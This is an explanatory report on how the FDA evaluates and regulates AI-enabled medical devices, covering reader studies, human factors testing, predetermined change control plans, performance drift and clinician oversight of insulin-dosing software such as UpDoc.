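In a reader study, clinicians interpret cases with and without the software, and the maker compares their accuracy. The FDA says these studies are typically the main evidence for AI that helps clinicians make decisions from medical images.

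OsteoDetect, which marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays, is an early example. The FDA authorized it through the De Novo route in 2018. According to the agency's decision summary, 24 clinicians read 200 cases with and without the software. With it, they missed an average of about 20 of every 100 fractures instead of 25, which raised their sensitivity from about 75% to 80%. They also raised slightly fewer false alarms, and their average specificity rose from about 89% to 91%.

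In a separate standalone test, OsteoDetect found about 92% of fractures. The two tests used different images, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that clinicians rejected or overlooked some of the software's correct marks. The standalone figure would have overstated what patients gain when a clinician makes the final decision.

An average can also hide new mistakes. If clinicians go from finding 75 of 100 fractures to finding 80, the software may have helped them find five more and done no harm. Or it may have helped them find 12 more but led to seven errors of omission, in which they missed fractures they would have found alone because the software marked nothing and they stopped looking. The average is the same in both cases, so measuring how well clinicians catch the software's errors requires separate results for the cases it got wrong.

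### Human factors testing

Human factors testing checks whether people can understand and operate a device without causing harm. The maker first identifies the critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or skipped. People similar to the intended users then perform those tasks on the finished design while observers record their mistakes. For an insulin program, entering a patient's weight would probably be a critical task. A tester could give nurses a chart in pounds and a screen that requires entries in kilograms, then count how many notice the difference. For an app such as UpDoc, the people tested would have to include patients.

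Such a test can reveal a confusing screen that neither of the other methods would detect, but it usually has few participants. The FDA's 2016 general human factors guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group. If one nurse in 50 would make a certain mistake, there is about a 74% chance that none of 15 nurses will make it during the test. Testers therefore learn more from asking why a participant hesitated or went wrong than from counting errors.

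Passing the test also doesn't prove that users will recognize bad advice. A nurse can correctly enter the weight, read the recommended dose and give it, even though the software miscalculated that dose. To find out whether nurses would notice, the maker has to include wrong recommendations in the test.

A device without a critical task may not need a human factors validation report. In that case, the FDA lets the maker decide whether to use a usability evaluation as evidence that it has controlled a risk. For more complex devices, the agency suggests a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next. Of the methods in the draft, this comes closest to observing oversight as it happens.

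### A device that needs no clinician to interpret its result

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. It checks adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can lead to blindness. A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, and no clinician has to approve the recommendation first.

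This device's result doesn't depend on a reader, so a reader study would not have suited it. The maker enrolled 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, where clinic staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures. It compared the software's results with those of an expert reading center, which worked from more detailed images. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them (87%). It cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%).

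The software's false alarms were much more likely to be caught than its missed cases. It wrongly flagged 65 patients, but an eye specialist would examine them and could correct the error. The 25 patients it wrongly cleared would normally return in a year. So although the device was autonomous, a clinician's review still protected patients from false alarms.

This evidence was stronger in one respect than a reader study that uses stored images. The trial included ordinary clinic staff, real patients and photographs that sometimes failed, so it tested nearly everything that determined the result. A maker of assistive software would have to follow clinicians through real decisions to test as much. A device with only two possible answers is also easier to score than one that holds a conversation. For generative AI, the FDA is seeking feedback on a competency-based approach, according to RAPS's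 *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

### What the tests miss

Many AI devices reach the market with less evidence than OsteoDetect or IDx-DR had. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public records of 903 devices. About 56% of the records reported a clinical performance study, and 24% stated explicitly that the maker had done none. Makers studied clinicians less often than the 56% suggests, because a clinical performance study can consist of running the software on stored scans.

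Good reader studies have limits too. Participants know someone is testing them, so they may examine each case more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift. In a study of old cases, their decisions don't affect any patient. They also don't have to justify disagreeing with the software to a patient or colleague, so disagreeing is easier than it would be at work.

The mix of cases is usually different as well. If one patient in 100 has a disease, a study of 200 typical patients would contain about two who have it, which is too few to measure anything. Researchers therefore add more. Suppose the software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and half the cases in the study have the disease:

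| Per 1,000 cases | Study, 500 with the disease | Clinic, 10 with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the software misses | 50 | 1 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 8% |

In the study, the software misses disease in about one of every 20 cases, so readers have good reason to keep looking. In the clinic, it does so in one of every 1,000, and a doctor who has seen it clear hundreds of healthy patients correctly may stop checking. Alarms are nearly always right in the study but nearly always wrong in the clinic, where doctors may start to dismiss the correct ones. The study could therefore be a poor guide to how clinicians respond to both kinds of error in practice.

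Reader studies also typically end before clinicians have formed habits in using the device. In its April 2026 draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, the regulators' group IMDRF lists automation bias, "verification fatigue" and the loss of clinical knowledge among the risks of working with AI. It warns that such risks may develop over time and may not be detectable in testing or early use.

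The FDA includes changes in users' behavior among the things a plan for monitoring a device after release could track, but it generally doesn't require such a plan for 510(k) clearance. A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians are still catching errors a year after installation may have to measure this without the maker's help.

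## How may a cleared AI device change, and who checks the change?

When the FDA clears an AI device, it reviews one version of the software. The maker may later retrain the model on new patient records, and the new version may give different advice about the same patient. Clinicians would then be relying on software that the FDA hasn't reviewed.

The FDA usually checks changes to a device by reviewing it again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker of a 510(k)-cleared device must make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A device with premarket approval needs one for almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness at all. Makers document smaller changes in their own records. These rules work well enough for a product that changes every few years,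 but if every retraining needs a new submission, a maker may delay improvements it already knows how to make.

The maker can avoid this delay with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which sets out the planned changes and the tests each must pass. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If a planned update later passes its tests, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. The maker therefore checks each update using methods the FDA has already reviewed. Plans are optional, and adding one to a device already on sale requires a new submission.

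### From discussion paper to statute

The FDA introduced PCCPs in an April 2019 discussion paper and promised in its January 2021 action plan to develop the idea. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes the early concept as a new regulatory pathway for adaptive algorithms.

The FDA began authorizing devices with plans for later software changes before it had issued guidance on such plans. In February 2020 it authorized Caption Guidance, which shows health professionals without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. The maker's submission included a plan for later changes to the software.

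Congress wrote PCCPs into law in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change consistent with an authorized plan needs no new 510(k) or supplement to a premarket approval, as long as the device keeps its intended use. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The section covers all kinds of devices, with or without AI. It also lets the FDA decide when to require performance standards for the changes, labeling that keeps the device safe to use as it changes, and notification if the device doesn't function as intended under the plan.

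The FDA published draft guidance on PCCPs for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version on December 4, 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) and the law firm Ropes & Gray both found the two versions largely the same. The final version covers all AI, not only machine learning as the draft did, and gives more detail on labeling. It also leaves some room for changes to a device's indications for use, which describe the conditions and patients the device is for. For example, a maker might plan to add another compatible device. Baumhardt notes that the FDA replaced a recommendation for "real-world monitoring" with one for post-market surveillance plans and procedures, which suggests a more formal approach.

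The FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, and that version is now on its website. The agency's page for it, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lists no changes from the December text. A summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens describes the same three-part plan and similar labeling advice. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions a decision flowchart and example scenarios, which the December text also had. The December text was already final, although Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) calls it "initial" guidance that the FDA finalized in August.

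The revisions therefore appear to be small, and some may have been political. The December text took its definition of AI from an executive order by President Biden that Ropes & Gray expected the Trump administration to rescind. The FDA also seems to have edited the December text without changing its date. In a list of patient characteristics, Ropes & Gray and a transcript, Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), both have "gender," but the FDA's own copy now has "sex."

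### The three parts of a plan

Suppose a company sells an alarm that warns nurses of sepsis and wants to retrain it every year. According to the December text, the company's plan for retraining should have three parts.

The description of modifications lists each change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects. The FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. For example, "Retrain once a year on records from the same kinds of patients, to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within two percentage points of the original" would be much closer to what the agency wants than "Improve the algorithm," which would be too vague.

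The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- **Data management.** The maker explains how it will collect new records and keep the test cases away from the people retraining the model.
- **Retraining.** The maker identifies which parts of the software may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
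- **Performance evaluation.** The maker sets the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks in advance.
- **Update procedures.** The maker explains how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the device afterward.

The performance evaluation should compare an update with both the original device and the latest version. If the company compared each new version of the alarm only with the previous one, the alarm could lose two percentage points of sensitivity every year and still pass each time. After five years, its sensitivity would be 10 points lower than when the FDA reviewed it.

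The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. For example, one update might let the alarm use readings from a new brand of monitor, and another might retrain the model on data from the old brand. Each could be safe alone, but the retrained model might do badly with the new monitor.

If an update fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker should record the failure and not release the update. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a corrupted data file. This is reasonable, but it lets a company that wants to release an update decide why the update failed. A second test also makes a bad update more likely to pass by luck. If the chance of that is 5% on one test, the chance of passing at least one of two independent tests is nearly 10%.

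A maker that departs from its plan may have to make another submission. The FDA would also generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seek to seize it or get an injunction against its sale.

### Which changes can a plan cover?

The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable. The maker may retrain the software on new data from the same patient population and the same type of input to improve its measured performance. The maker may extend the software to new inputs or equipment, such as another model of scanner. It may also adapt the software to a particular group within the original population, for example if there was too little data on that group before.

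The agency illustrates the limits with six hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Skin lesion software | Use on more phones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
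| Ventilator settings software | Better settings for a group of patients at particular sites | The same change, tested against a different reference standard |
| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Higher sensitivity and specificity | A claim of better performance in a subset of children |
| Feeding tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |
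| Imaging system sold with a drug | Faster detection of lesions | Use in a new patient population or with a new dosing regimen |

In the ventilator example, the maker had planned the right change but couldn't run the agreed test. It had to use a different reference standard (the best available answer against which a maker scores its software). The new version might well be better, but the FDA had authorized the change only if it passed the agreed test.

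The skin lesion example shows that a maker can't use a plan for technical improvements to remove the clinician. The original software helps a primary care provider make a diagnosis. The new version would analyze the lesion for the patient and advise them to see a dermatologist. The FDA requires a new submission because a version for patients brings risks that the plan didn't address.

Even a suitable type of change may be too risky for a particular device, and the FDA decides case by case. Other companies that use an updated device as a predicate must compare their product with the version from before the changes under the plan, so they can't claim equivalence to a version the FDA never reviewed. If the maker later gets a new clearance for a device that includes the changes, that device can serve as a predicate. But the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether changes made under the plan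 were adequate. It asks only for a summary to understand how the current device works.

### Automatic updates and local updates

The maker should state in the plan whether each change will be automatic or manual. Automatic changes, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, are those an adaptive model makes to itself. A manual change involves a person at some point. That person may be an engineer at the company who reads the test results and releases the update, so "manual" doesn't mean a clinician approved it.

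For automatic changes, the FDA suggests limiting how much the software can change. For example, an insulin program might be allowed to adjust its usual starting dose only between 0.15 and 0.25 units per kilogram as results come in. The maker proposes these limits in advance and the FDA reviews them, but the patient's doctor has no say in them.

It is unclear whether the FDA has authorized any device that learns continuously. In a January 2025 webinar, transcribed in the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), Nicholas Petrick of the FDA confirmed that the guidance applies to such devices, but no one at the webinar named one, and the December text doesn't either. In every example of a permitted change, the maker tests the new version before releasing it. That is feasible for a yearly update, but a model that changes after every patient can't go through a full comparison each time, so patients would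 depend much more on the boundaries.

The maker should also state whether a change will be the same on every device (global) or differ between hospitals or patients (local). The change to the ventilator software is local, because the maker installs the retrained model only at the sites it suits. A local update can make the software fit a hospital's patients better. But a doctor who works at two hospitals might get different recommendations for the same patient, and experience with the software at one hospital could mislead the doctor at the other.

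Local versions are also harder to test, because each hospital has fewer cases. If software detects a condition in 40 of the 50 patients who have it at a hospital, its measured sensitivity is 80%. With so few patients, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. The hospital would have trouble telling whether a local update had made the software better or worse.

### An update that makes alerts less reliable

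An update that finds more patients who need help can still leave clinicians with the wrong idea of how far to trust the software. Suppose a hospital uses the sepsis alarm on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. An update raises the alarm's sensitivity from 80% to 90% and lowers its specificity from 90% to 80%. Lowering the risk score at which the alarm sounds can have this effect, even if the maker doesn't retrain the model.

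| Per 1,000 patients | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 40 | 45 |
| Missed cases of sepsis | 10 | 5 |
| False alerts | 95 | 190 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 30% | 19% |

The alarm now catches five more patients with sepsis, some of whom may survive because of it. It also gives 95 more false alerts, or 19 for each additional patient found. Nurses who have learned that about three in 10 alerts are correct will trust the new alerts too much. They will also slightly underestimate how reassuring a silent alarm is, because it now misses half as many cases.

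After a few weeks of extra false alerts, the nurses may start dismissing too many alerts. If they used to respond to every alert but now dismiss five of the 45 correct ones, they will treat no more sepsis patients than before, despite the extra work.

Whether a plan would allow this update depends on how the maker wrote the plan. The FDA asks makers how they will test that a gain in sensitivity doesn't cause an unacceptable loss of specificity, but lets each maker define "unacceptable" in its plan. The update would fail under the shoulder ultrasound assistant's plan, which requires both sensitivity and specificity to improve. The FDA's short summary of the feeding tube plan mentions a target only for sensitivity, though a real plan would contain more detail.

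The right limit also depends on the consequences of a false alert. The feeding tube software moves suspicious X-rays up a radiologist's reading list. If it flags too many, the radiologist reads some images in a less useful order but still reads them all. A false sepsis alarm interrupts a nurse, who may have to leave another patient to respond to it.

The FDA asks makers to consider whether testing on stored data is enough or whether users need to interact with the updated device. Stored data wouldn't be enough for a change like this one, because the maker also needs to know whether nurses will keep responding once false alerts have doubled.

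### Who hears about an update?

The December guidance doesn't call for a clinician or hospital to approve an update. The FDA only asks makers to consider whether users will be able to read the new labeling before installing the update, or to opt out of it. Opting out would give a hospital time to test the new version on its own past cases, but it could also leave patients with an old version that has a known fault. A right to refuse every update therefore wouldn't necessarily make patients safer.

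The FDA relies mainly on labeling to inform users. The labeling should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized predetermined change control plan, so that users know its performance, inputs or use may change. After an update, the maker should revise the labeling to describe the change, the data behind it, the device's current performance and how users will learn about changes, for instance through a version history. The labeling shouldn't describe planned changes not yet made, because users might think those changes were already in place. The device's public FDA summary should also outline the plan, though the maker can leave out trade secrets.

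A night nurse is unlikely to see any of this, since the maker may send its release notes to the hospital's IT department. A general statement that the device has a PCCP wouldn't help the nurse decide how to respond to an alarm. A short on-screen notice would be more useful, such as "Since Monday, this alarm has been catching more cases of sepsis, but about four in five alerts are now false."

Some of the FDA's questions to makers come closer to what the nurse needs. The agency asks how they will show the software's version when a user reviews an output, and how they will communicate changes in performance. It also asks whether they will rerun earlier patients' data through the new model and tell patients and users about meaningful differences. That might give someone whom the old version had wrongly cleared another chance to be diagnosed. But these are questions for makers to consider, and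 the FDA notes that not all of them apply to every device.

Ropes & Gray reports that companies asked the FDA to confirm they could update labeling electronically, and that the final guidance doesn't address the request. The answer could matter in practice because paper instructions are hard to keep current when software changes several times a year.

### Software can get worse without changing

An AI model can become less effective over time even if no one changes it. The trade magazine 24x7 calls this "performance drift" and attributes it partly to changes in clinical practice. For example, a sepsis alarm that relies on patterns in how doctors order blood tests might lose accuracy when the hospital adopts a new testing policy.

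The reliability of alerts can also change while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the example above, about 30% of the original alarm's alerts were correct when 50 of 1,000 patients had sepsis. If the hospital starts using it on healthier wards, where only 20 in 1,000 have sepsis, it will give 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. Only 14% of its alerts will then be correct, a bigger drop than the update caused, and there will be no release notes because the software hasn't changed.

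On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect "changes in input and output" (quoted in Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). Monitoring inputs can give an earlier warning. For example, a hospital can see within days that its patients are older than before, but may need weeks to confirm which patients had sepsis and whether a sepsis alarm was right.

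The topics also included human-AI interaction and what should trigger reassessment of a device, according to Mondaq. Fenwick says the FDA asked about having human experts review performance, which would be review after the fact. The FDA linked the request to a November 2024 meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, where participants discussed how to evaluate devices after deployment.

The comment period closed on December 1, 2025. The FDA had said the request didn't set out new guidance or expectations. In August 2026 it was again asking for ideas, in its discussion paper on generative AI. Products built on another company's general-purpose model pose another difficulty, because that company may update the model on its own schedule.

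### Are PCCPs good for patients?

The best argument for PCCPs is that they let makers fix problems sooner. If an alarm works poorly for a group of patients because the original data included too few of them, the maker can collect more data, retrain the model and release the improvement as soon as it passes the agreed tests. Without a plan, those patients would have to wait for another FDA review. Drift strengthens the argument, because a model that was accurate when the FDA cleared it may need retraining to stay accurate.

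Agreeing on the tests early also helps, because a company that has already spent money on an update may be tempted to choose the measurement that makes the update look best. Under a PCCP, the company has to choose before it knows the results. The PCCP may also lead to better monitoring, since the FDA expects makers to track safety and effectiveness as they make changes under the plan.

The main drawback is that the FDA approves the test without seeing the result. In an ordinary review, the agency's scientists can examine the data and ask about anything odd, such as an improvement that comes entirely from one hospital. With a PCCP, the maker may be the only one to examine the data. The FDA can withhold clearance of a plan if a company's past violations of quality rules raise serious safety concerns, but that doesn't help much with a new company, which has no record. Baumhardt wonders whether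 the FDA will reject plans from makers that have had trouble controlling design changes. That would be sensible, because a plan relies on the maker's ability to control them.

Companies have different doubts. Ropes & Gray notes that a plan takes substantial work up front, and that it's not yet clear whether makers will release changes faster. The FDA often tells makers to discuss their plans with the agency individually, which the firm fears could lead to inconsistent advice and deter some companies. Baumhardt and Ropes & Gray both report that the FDA won't let makers establish a plan through a special 510(k), a route for certain changes to a company's own device. Jessica Paulsen of the FDA said in the agency's webinar that the amount of information involved may make a new plan difficult to review that way.

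PCCPs seem well suited to changes that a maker can test fully without clinicians, such as making skin lesion software work on another phone. They seem less suited to changes that affect how often clinicians get alerts or how much clinicians should trust those alerts. For these changes, the FDA could use its power under section 515C to set a maximum number of false alerts per 1,000 patients and require an on-screen notice when the rate changes. It could also ask the maker to test the new version with nurses before switching it on across a hospital.

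## Who checks the dose when software calculates it?

Someone has to notice when a dosing program gets a dose wrong. With some products, that person is a doctor who sees every suggestion. With others it is a nurse or the patient, and sometimes nobody can intervene until the drug is in the body. The table lists the products roughly in order from the most clinician approval to the least.

| Software | Who approves what the patient gets | FDA status |
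|---|---|---|
| Flag for low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin | The doctor | Non-device CDS, if the doctor can review its basis |
| Suggestion of a single antibiotic | The doctor | Device, with enforcement discretion if no other choice is appropriate |
| Advice to treat digoxin poisoning | The doctor, in a hurry | Regulated device |
| Hospital insulin calculator | The nurse, for each dose | Regulated device |
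| UpDoc | A clinician approves the plan, and the patient follows each instruction | Regulated device |
| Mealtime insulin calculator for patients | The patient | Regulated device |
| Automated insulin delivery | Nobody, for most adjustments | Regulated device |

### Suggestions to a prescriber

Digoxin is a heart drug with little room between a useful dose and a poisonous one, and low potassium makes it more dangerous. One of the two digoxin examples in the FDA's guidance on decision support is a program that flags a low potassium or magnesium result when a doctor orders the drug. The program can be non-device clinical decision support (CDS) because it compares a test result with a preset range and leaves the doctor to decide what to do. For example, the doctor might correct the potassium first, choose a lower dose or go ahead.

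The other program uses a patient's symptoms, diagnosis and blood level of digoxin to assess whether the drug has poisoned the patient, and indicates an antidote if the risk is high. The FDA regulates it as a device because it gives a specific directive and the doctor has to act quickly. Both programs use ordinary laboratory results, so they differ in how much they leave to the doctor and how much time the doctor has.

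The distinction is sensible, but the unregulated flag can still lead to a harmful error of omission, for example if it reads last month's potassium result instead of today's and gives no warning.

The antibiotic program in the FDA's example recommends one drug based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It leaves the dose to the doctor, who would also need to know about the patient's allergies and kidney function, which are not among the program's inputs.

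Patients who use a mealtime insulin calculator have to check the dose themselves. They enter the carbohydrates in a meal, a glucose reading and any planned exercise, and the program calculates a dose. It fails criterion 3 because its user isn't a health care professional, and criterion 4 because the decision is urgent. Suppose a man needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and guesses that his lunch contains 60 grams when it contains 30. The calculator recommends six units instead of three, and only he could catch his mistake.

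### Doctors dismiss most drug alerts

A warning only helps if the prescriber takes notice of it. In a 2018 study in the Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined three years of medication alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs.

The researchers judged about 60% of those overrides appropriate across all the types of alert they studied, but the figure varied widely by type. Clinicians were right to dismiss warnings about duplicate drugs 98% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when the alert suggested a different medication based on the patient's kidney function. In patients with kidney problems, a normal dose of a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys can build up to a dangerous level.

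In a study of intensive care published in BMJ Quality & Safety the same year, Adrian Wong and colleagues judged 82% of overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries for every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones.

These figures are eight years old, and hospitals may have improved their alerts since. Still, the figures show why an override rate is hard to interpret on its own. A hospital could lower its rate by switching off the duplicate-drug warnings that doctors were right to ignore. Doctors would still ignore the kidney warnings as often as before, unless having fewer alerts made them pay more attention.

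### A nurse who confirms each dose

Hospital insulin calculators such as Glucommander and EndoTool use approval of each output. An early version of Glucommander, which Paul Davidson, Dennis Steed and Bruce Bode described in Diabetes Care in 2005, shows what the nurse is being asked to confirm. It was for insulin given through a vein, and it used one short formula:

Units per hour = multiplier × (glucose in mg/dl − 60)

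The multiplier starts at 0.02. The program raises it if glucose stays too high and lowers it if glucose falls too far. A patient with a glucose of 260 would start on 0.02 × 200, or 4 units an hour. If the nurse types 620 instead of 260, the program recommends 11.2 units an hour.

A nurse could check the first dose with a pocket calculator. Six hours later, the program may have changed the multiplier several times, and the nurse would have to go through the earlier readings to judge whether the current multiplier makes sense. The nurse can check the program's inputs much more easily than its outputs. Sending the reading straight from the glucose meter prevents typing errors, but it also means the nurse no longer has to look at the number to enter it.

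Repetition makes checking doses harder. A patient on hourly doses gets 24 a day. If one in 1,000 were wrong, an error would occur about once every six weeks of continuous treatment, and the nurse would have confirmed hundreds of correct doses between errors.

### What UpDoc's clinician decides

With UpDoc, which isn't for people with type 1 diabetes, the clinician's main decision comes before the first dose. The clinician sets the insulin type, doses, adjustment rule and glucose targets, as well as what the FDA's decision summary calls safety protocols. These determine how the app responds to high or low glucose that isn't an emergency, and to related symptoms. The patient then reports readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing or talking, or through a linked glucose meter or sensor. The software calculates each new instruction from those reports and the clinician's settings.

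The FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, and published the company's summary with its clearance letter (FDA, 2025). According to that summary, a dose can change by at most 20% at a time unless the clinician chooses another limit. The app can raise the dose every three to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and lower it daily. Repeated reductions trigger a clinician review. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

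The lock is a useful safeguard because it doesn't depend on the clinician having thought of everything. The 20% limit gives less protection than it seems to, because four increases of 20%, three days apart, would take a patient from 14 units to 29 in under two weeks without exceeding it. The maximum dose prevents this, so it has to be set correctly.

### The evidence behind the clearance

The FDA's decision summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable," and the company reported in its own summary that it did no clinical testing. The evidence consisted of software documentation, cybersecurity work and human factors tests in which patients and clinicians performed the critical tasks. The patients varied in their experience with technology and with managing diabetes. The FDA concluded that users could operate the app without errors that would compromise safety, but the public summary doesn't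 give the number of participants or their results.

The case for clearing UpDoc this way is reasonable. Doctors have long given patients written rules for adjusting insulin at home. If the app applies the doctor's own rule correctly, the main new risk is that people will misunderstand the screen or enter the wrong information, and human factors tests check for those errors. UpDoc's predicate, d-Nav, also calculates insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes at home.

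But D-Nav raises doses no more than once a week, while UpDoc can raise them every three days. UpDoc also lets patients report their readings in conversation. Testing whether someone can report a low glucose reading in a quiet room can't establish whether she will do it at three in the morning, in her second week of using the app. A trial with real patients would have been better evidence of that.

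UpDoc's founders had run a small trial of an earlier voice assistant, which Ashwin Nayak, Sharif Vakili and colleagues published in JAMA Network Open in 2023. They randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to the assistant or usual care for eight weeks. The median time to reach the best insulin dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days without it. Thirteen of the 16 patients who used it got their glucose under control, compared with four of the 16 who didn't.

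Those large differences suggest that frequent adjustment helps people whose clinics would otherwise leave them on the same dose for weeks. The trial was too small to establish safety, because a harm that affects one patient in 20 has a 44% chance of not appearing among 16 patients. It also tested an earlier product, and the FDA's summary doesn't cite the trial as evidence for the cleared one.

### What UpDoc may change without a new clearance

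The FDA also authorized a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc. The FDA's decision summary announces six categories of change but lists only five, and the company's summary has five as well:

1. Default values and clinical definitions, such as the usual glucose goal, the number of readings that go into an average, the highest dose a clinician can set, and which symptoms count as signs of low glucose.
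2. Insulin products, including newly approved ones and their dosing ranges.
3. Dosing features, such as counting carbohydrates or using a sliding scale, in which the current glucose reading determines the dose.
4. The interface, including other languages and the layout of the clinician's portal.
5. Ways of entering data, such as a new glucose sensor or voice commands.

Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, meaning that identical inputs and settings always produce the same dose. The new version must pass all its automated tests. Data from a new source must exactly match what a patient would have typed, and no unit conversion errors are allowed. That last requirement should prevent the software from confusing pounds with kilograms, but a person could still confuse them.

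Deterministic logic makes software easier to test, but an update can still change a patient's dose. Suppose a woman's last five morning readings were 150, 145, 130, 120 and 115, and her treatment plan raises the dose if the average is above 130. All five average 132, so her dose goes up. If an update makes the app use only the last three, the average is about 122 and her dose stays the same. Both versions are deterministic. The plan for software updates forbids changes to "core clinical decision-making," but the summary doesn't define what that covers, and a clinician might well include this change.

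The company must tell users about updates through summaries in the portal and the app, and train clinicians when it adds features. Neither summary requires the clinician to approve an update before it affects a patient's plan.

### The language model and the calculator

The company has made claims about its use of language models, but the FDA's decision summary never mentions one. It describes a "Conversation Service," which talks with the patient, and a "Clinical Service." The company's summary gives UpDoc's common name as "drug dose calculator." These documents do not support the claim that the FDA has cleared a language model to decide how much insulin people take.

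The conversation can still affect the dose. If a patient says "one-fifteen" and the software records 150, the calculator will correctly apply the doctor's rule to the wrong number. The summary doesn't include how often the software mishears a reading.

### Two weeks of dose changes

The woman with type 2 diabetes who weighs 70 kilograms, this time with the correct weight, can show where a person could step in. Her plan is invented but stays within the limits in the company's summary. Her doctor starts her on 14 units at bedtime, with a maximum of 35. She tests her glucose before breakfast. Every three days, the app averages her last three readings and adds two units if the average is above 130 mg/dl. If any reading is below 70, it cuts that night's dose by about 10%.

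| Days | Morning readings (mg/dl) | Next dose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 182, 176, 170 | 16 units | Nothing |
| 4–6 | 168, 160, 158 | 18 units | Nothing |
| 7–9 | 128, 124, 115 | 20 units | The app records the 115 as 150 |
| 10–12 | 104, 148, 152 | 22 units | Her glucose falls during two nights, and she eats a snack without reporting it |
| 13–14 | 98, 64 | 20 units | The dose is now too high |

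A wrong rule is easiest to catch on the first day, when the doctor enters the plan. If the doctor means to add two units at a time but selects 20%, a colleague who reads the plan could notice. After that, the app repeats the mistake every three days, and the patient has no reason to suspect an error because she expects her dose to go up.

On day 9, the app records 150 instead of 115. This raises the average from 122 to 134, so the app adds two units when the dose should have stayed at 18. The patient could catch the error by checking what the app recorded. A doctor who opened the portal that afternoon would see 128, 124 and 150, which look like ordinary readings, so a linked meter would help more here than a second clinician.

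The missed lows are the most dangerous because they lead the app to raise her dose when she needs less insulin. She wakes up sweating on two nights, eats some biscuits and goes back to sleep, and the snacks raise her morning readings. If she reports the sweating, the app lowers her dose or locks, depending on the plan. If she doesn't, neither the app nor the doctor has any record of it. A continuous sensor would have recorded both lows, and could have woken her if she had turned on its alarm.

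The app first gets a reading that reveals the problem on day 14. It cuts the dose and, if the doctor set up the plan that way, tells her to eat something sweet. This is her first reduction, so it doesn't yet trigger a review by the clinician. Neither summary includes a requirement for the doctor to look at her data on a particular day, so a clinic that wanted a check in the first two weeks would have to schedule one itself.

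### When nobody approves the dose

Automated insulin delivery systems make most dosing decisions without anyone's approval. A system that adjusts the pump every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, too many for a patient or nurse to approve each one. The person wearing it supervises and can stop it. With most systems, the patient also still announces meals, so the mealtime dose depends partly on a carbohydrate estimate, as it does with an ordinary dose calculator.

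These systems have much stronger clinical evidence than UpDoc. Sue Brown and colleagues reported one of the main trials in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2019. They followed 168 people with type 1 diabetes for six months. Those using the automated system increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%. The others, who had a sensor and a pump that didn't adjust itself in this way, stayed at 59%.

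In the two-week example, an automated system would have cut back insulin during the first night-time low. But it can also act on a false reading. Sleeping on the sensor can compress the tissue around it and produce a false low reading, and the pump then holds back insulin the person needs. A false high reading is worse, because the pump may give too much insulin.

The iLet, a system the FDA cleared in 2023, needs only the user's body weight to start. This saves patients and clinicians from working out a long list of settings, but it makes the early doses depend heavily on that one number being correct. A weight entered in the wrong unit would probably do the most harm in the first days, before the system has many readings to adjust to.

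### Can language models catch prescribing errors?

Researchers have also tested software as the checker, using language models to review prescriptions. In a 2025 study in Cell Reports Medicine, Jasmine Ong and colleagues tried this on 91 errors planted in 40 invented cases from 16 specialties. Pharmacists working with a language model did better than either pharmacists or the model alone. For errors that could cause serious harm, their accuracy was 1.5 times that of pharmacists alone. Pharmacists and the model together still found only 61% of the errors.

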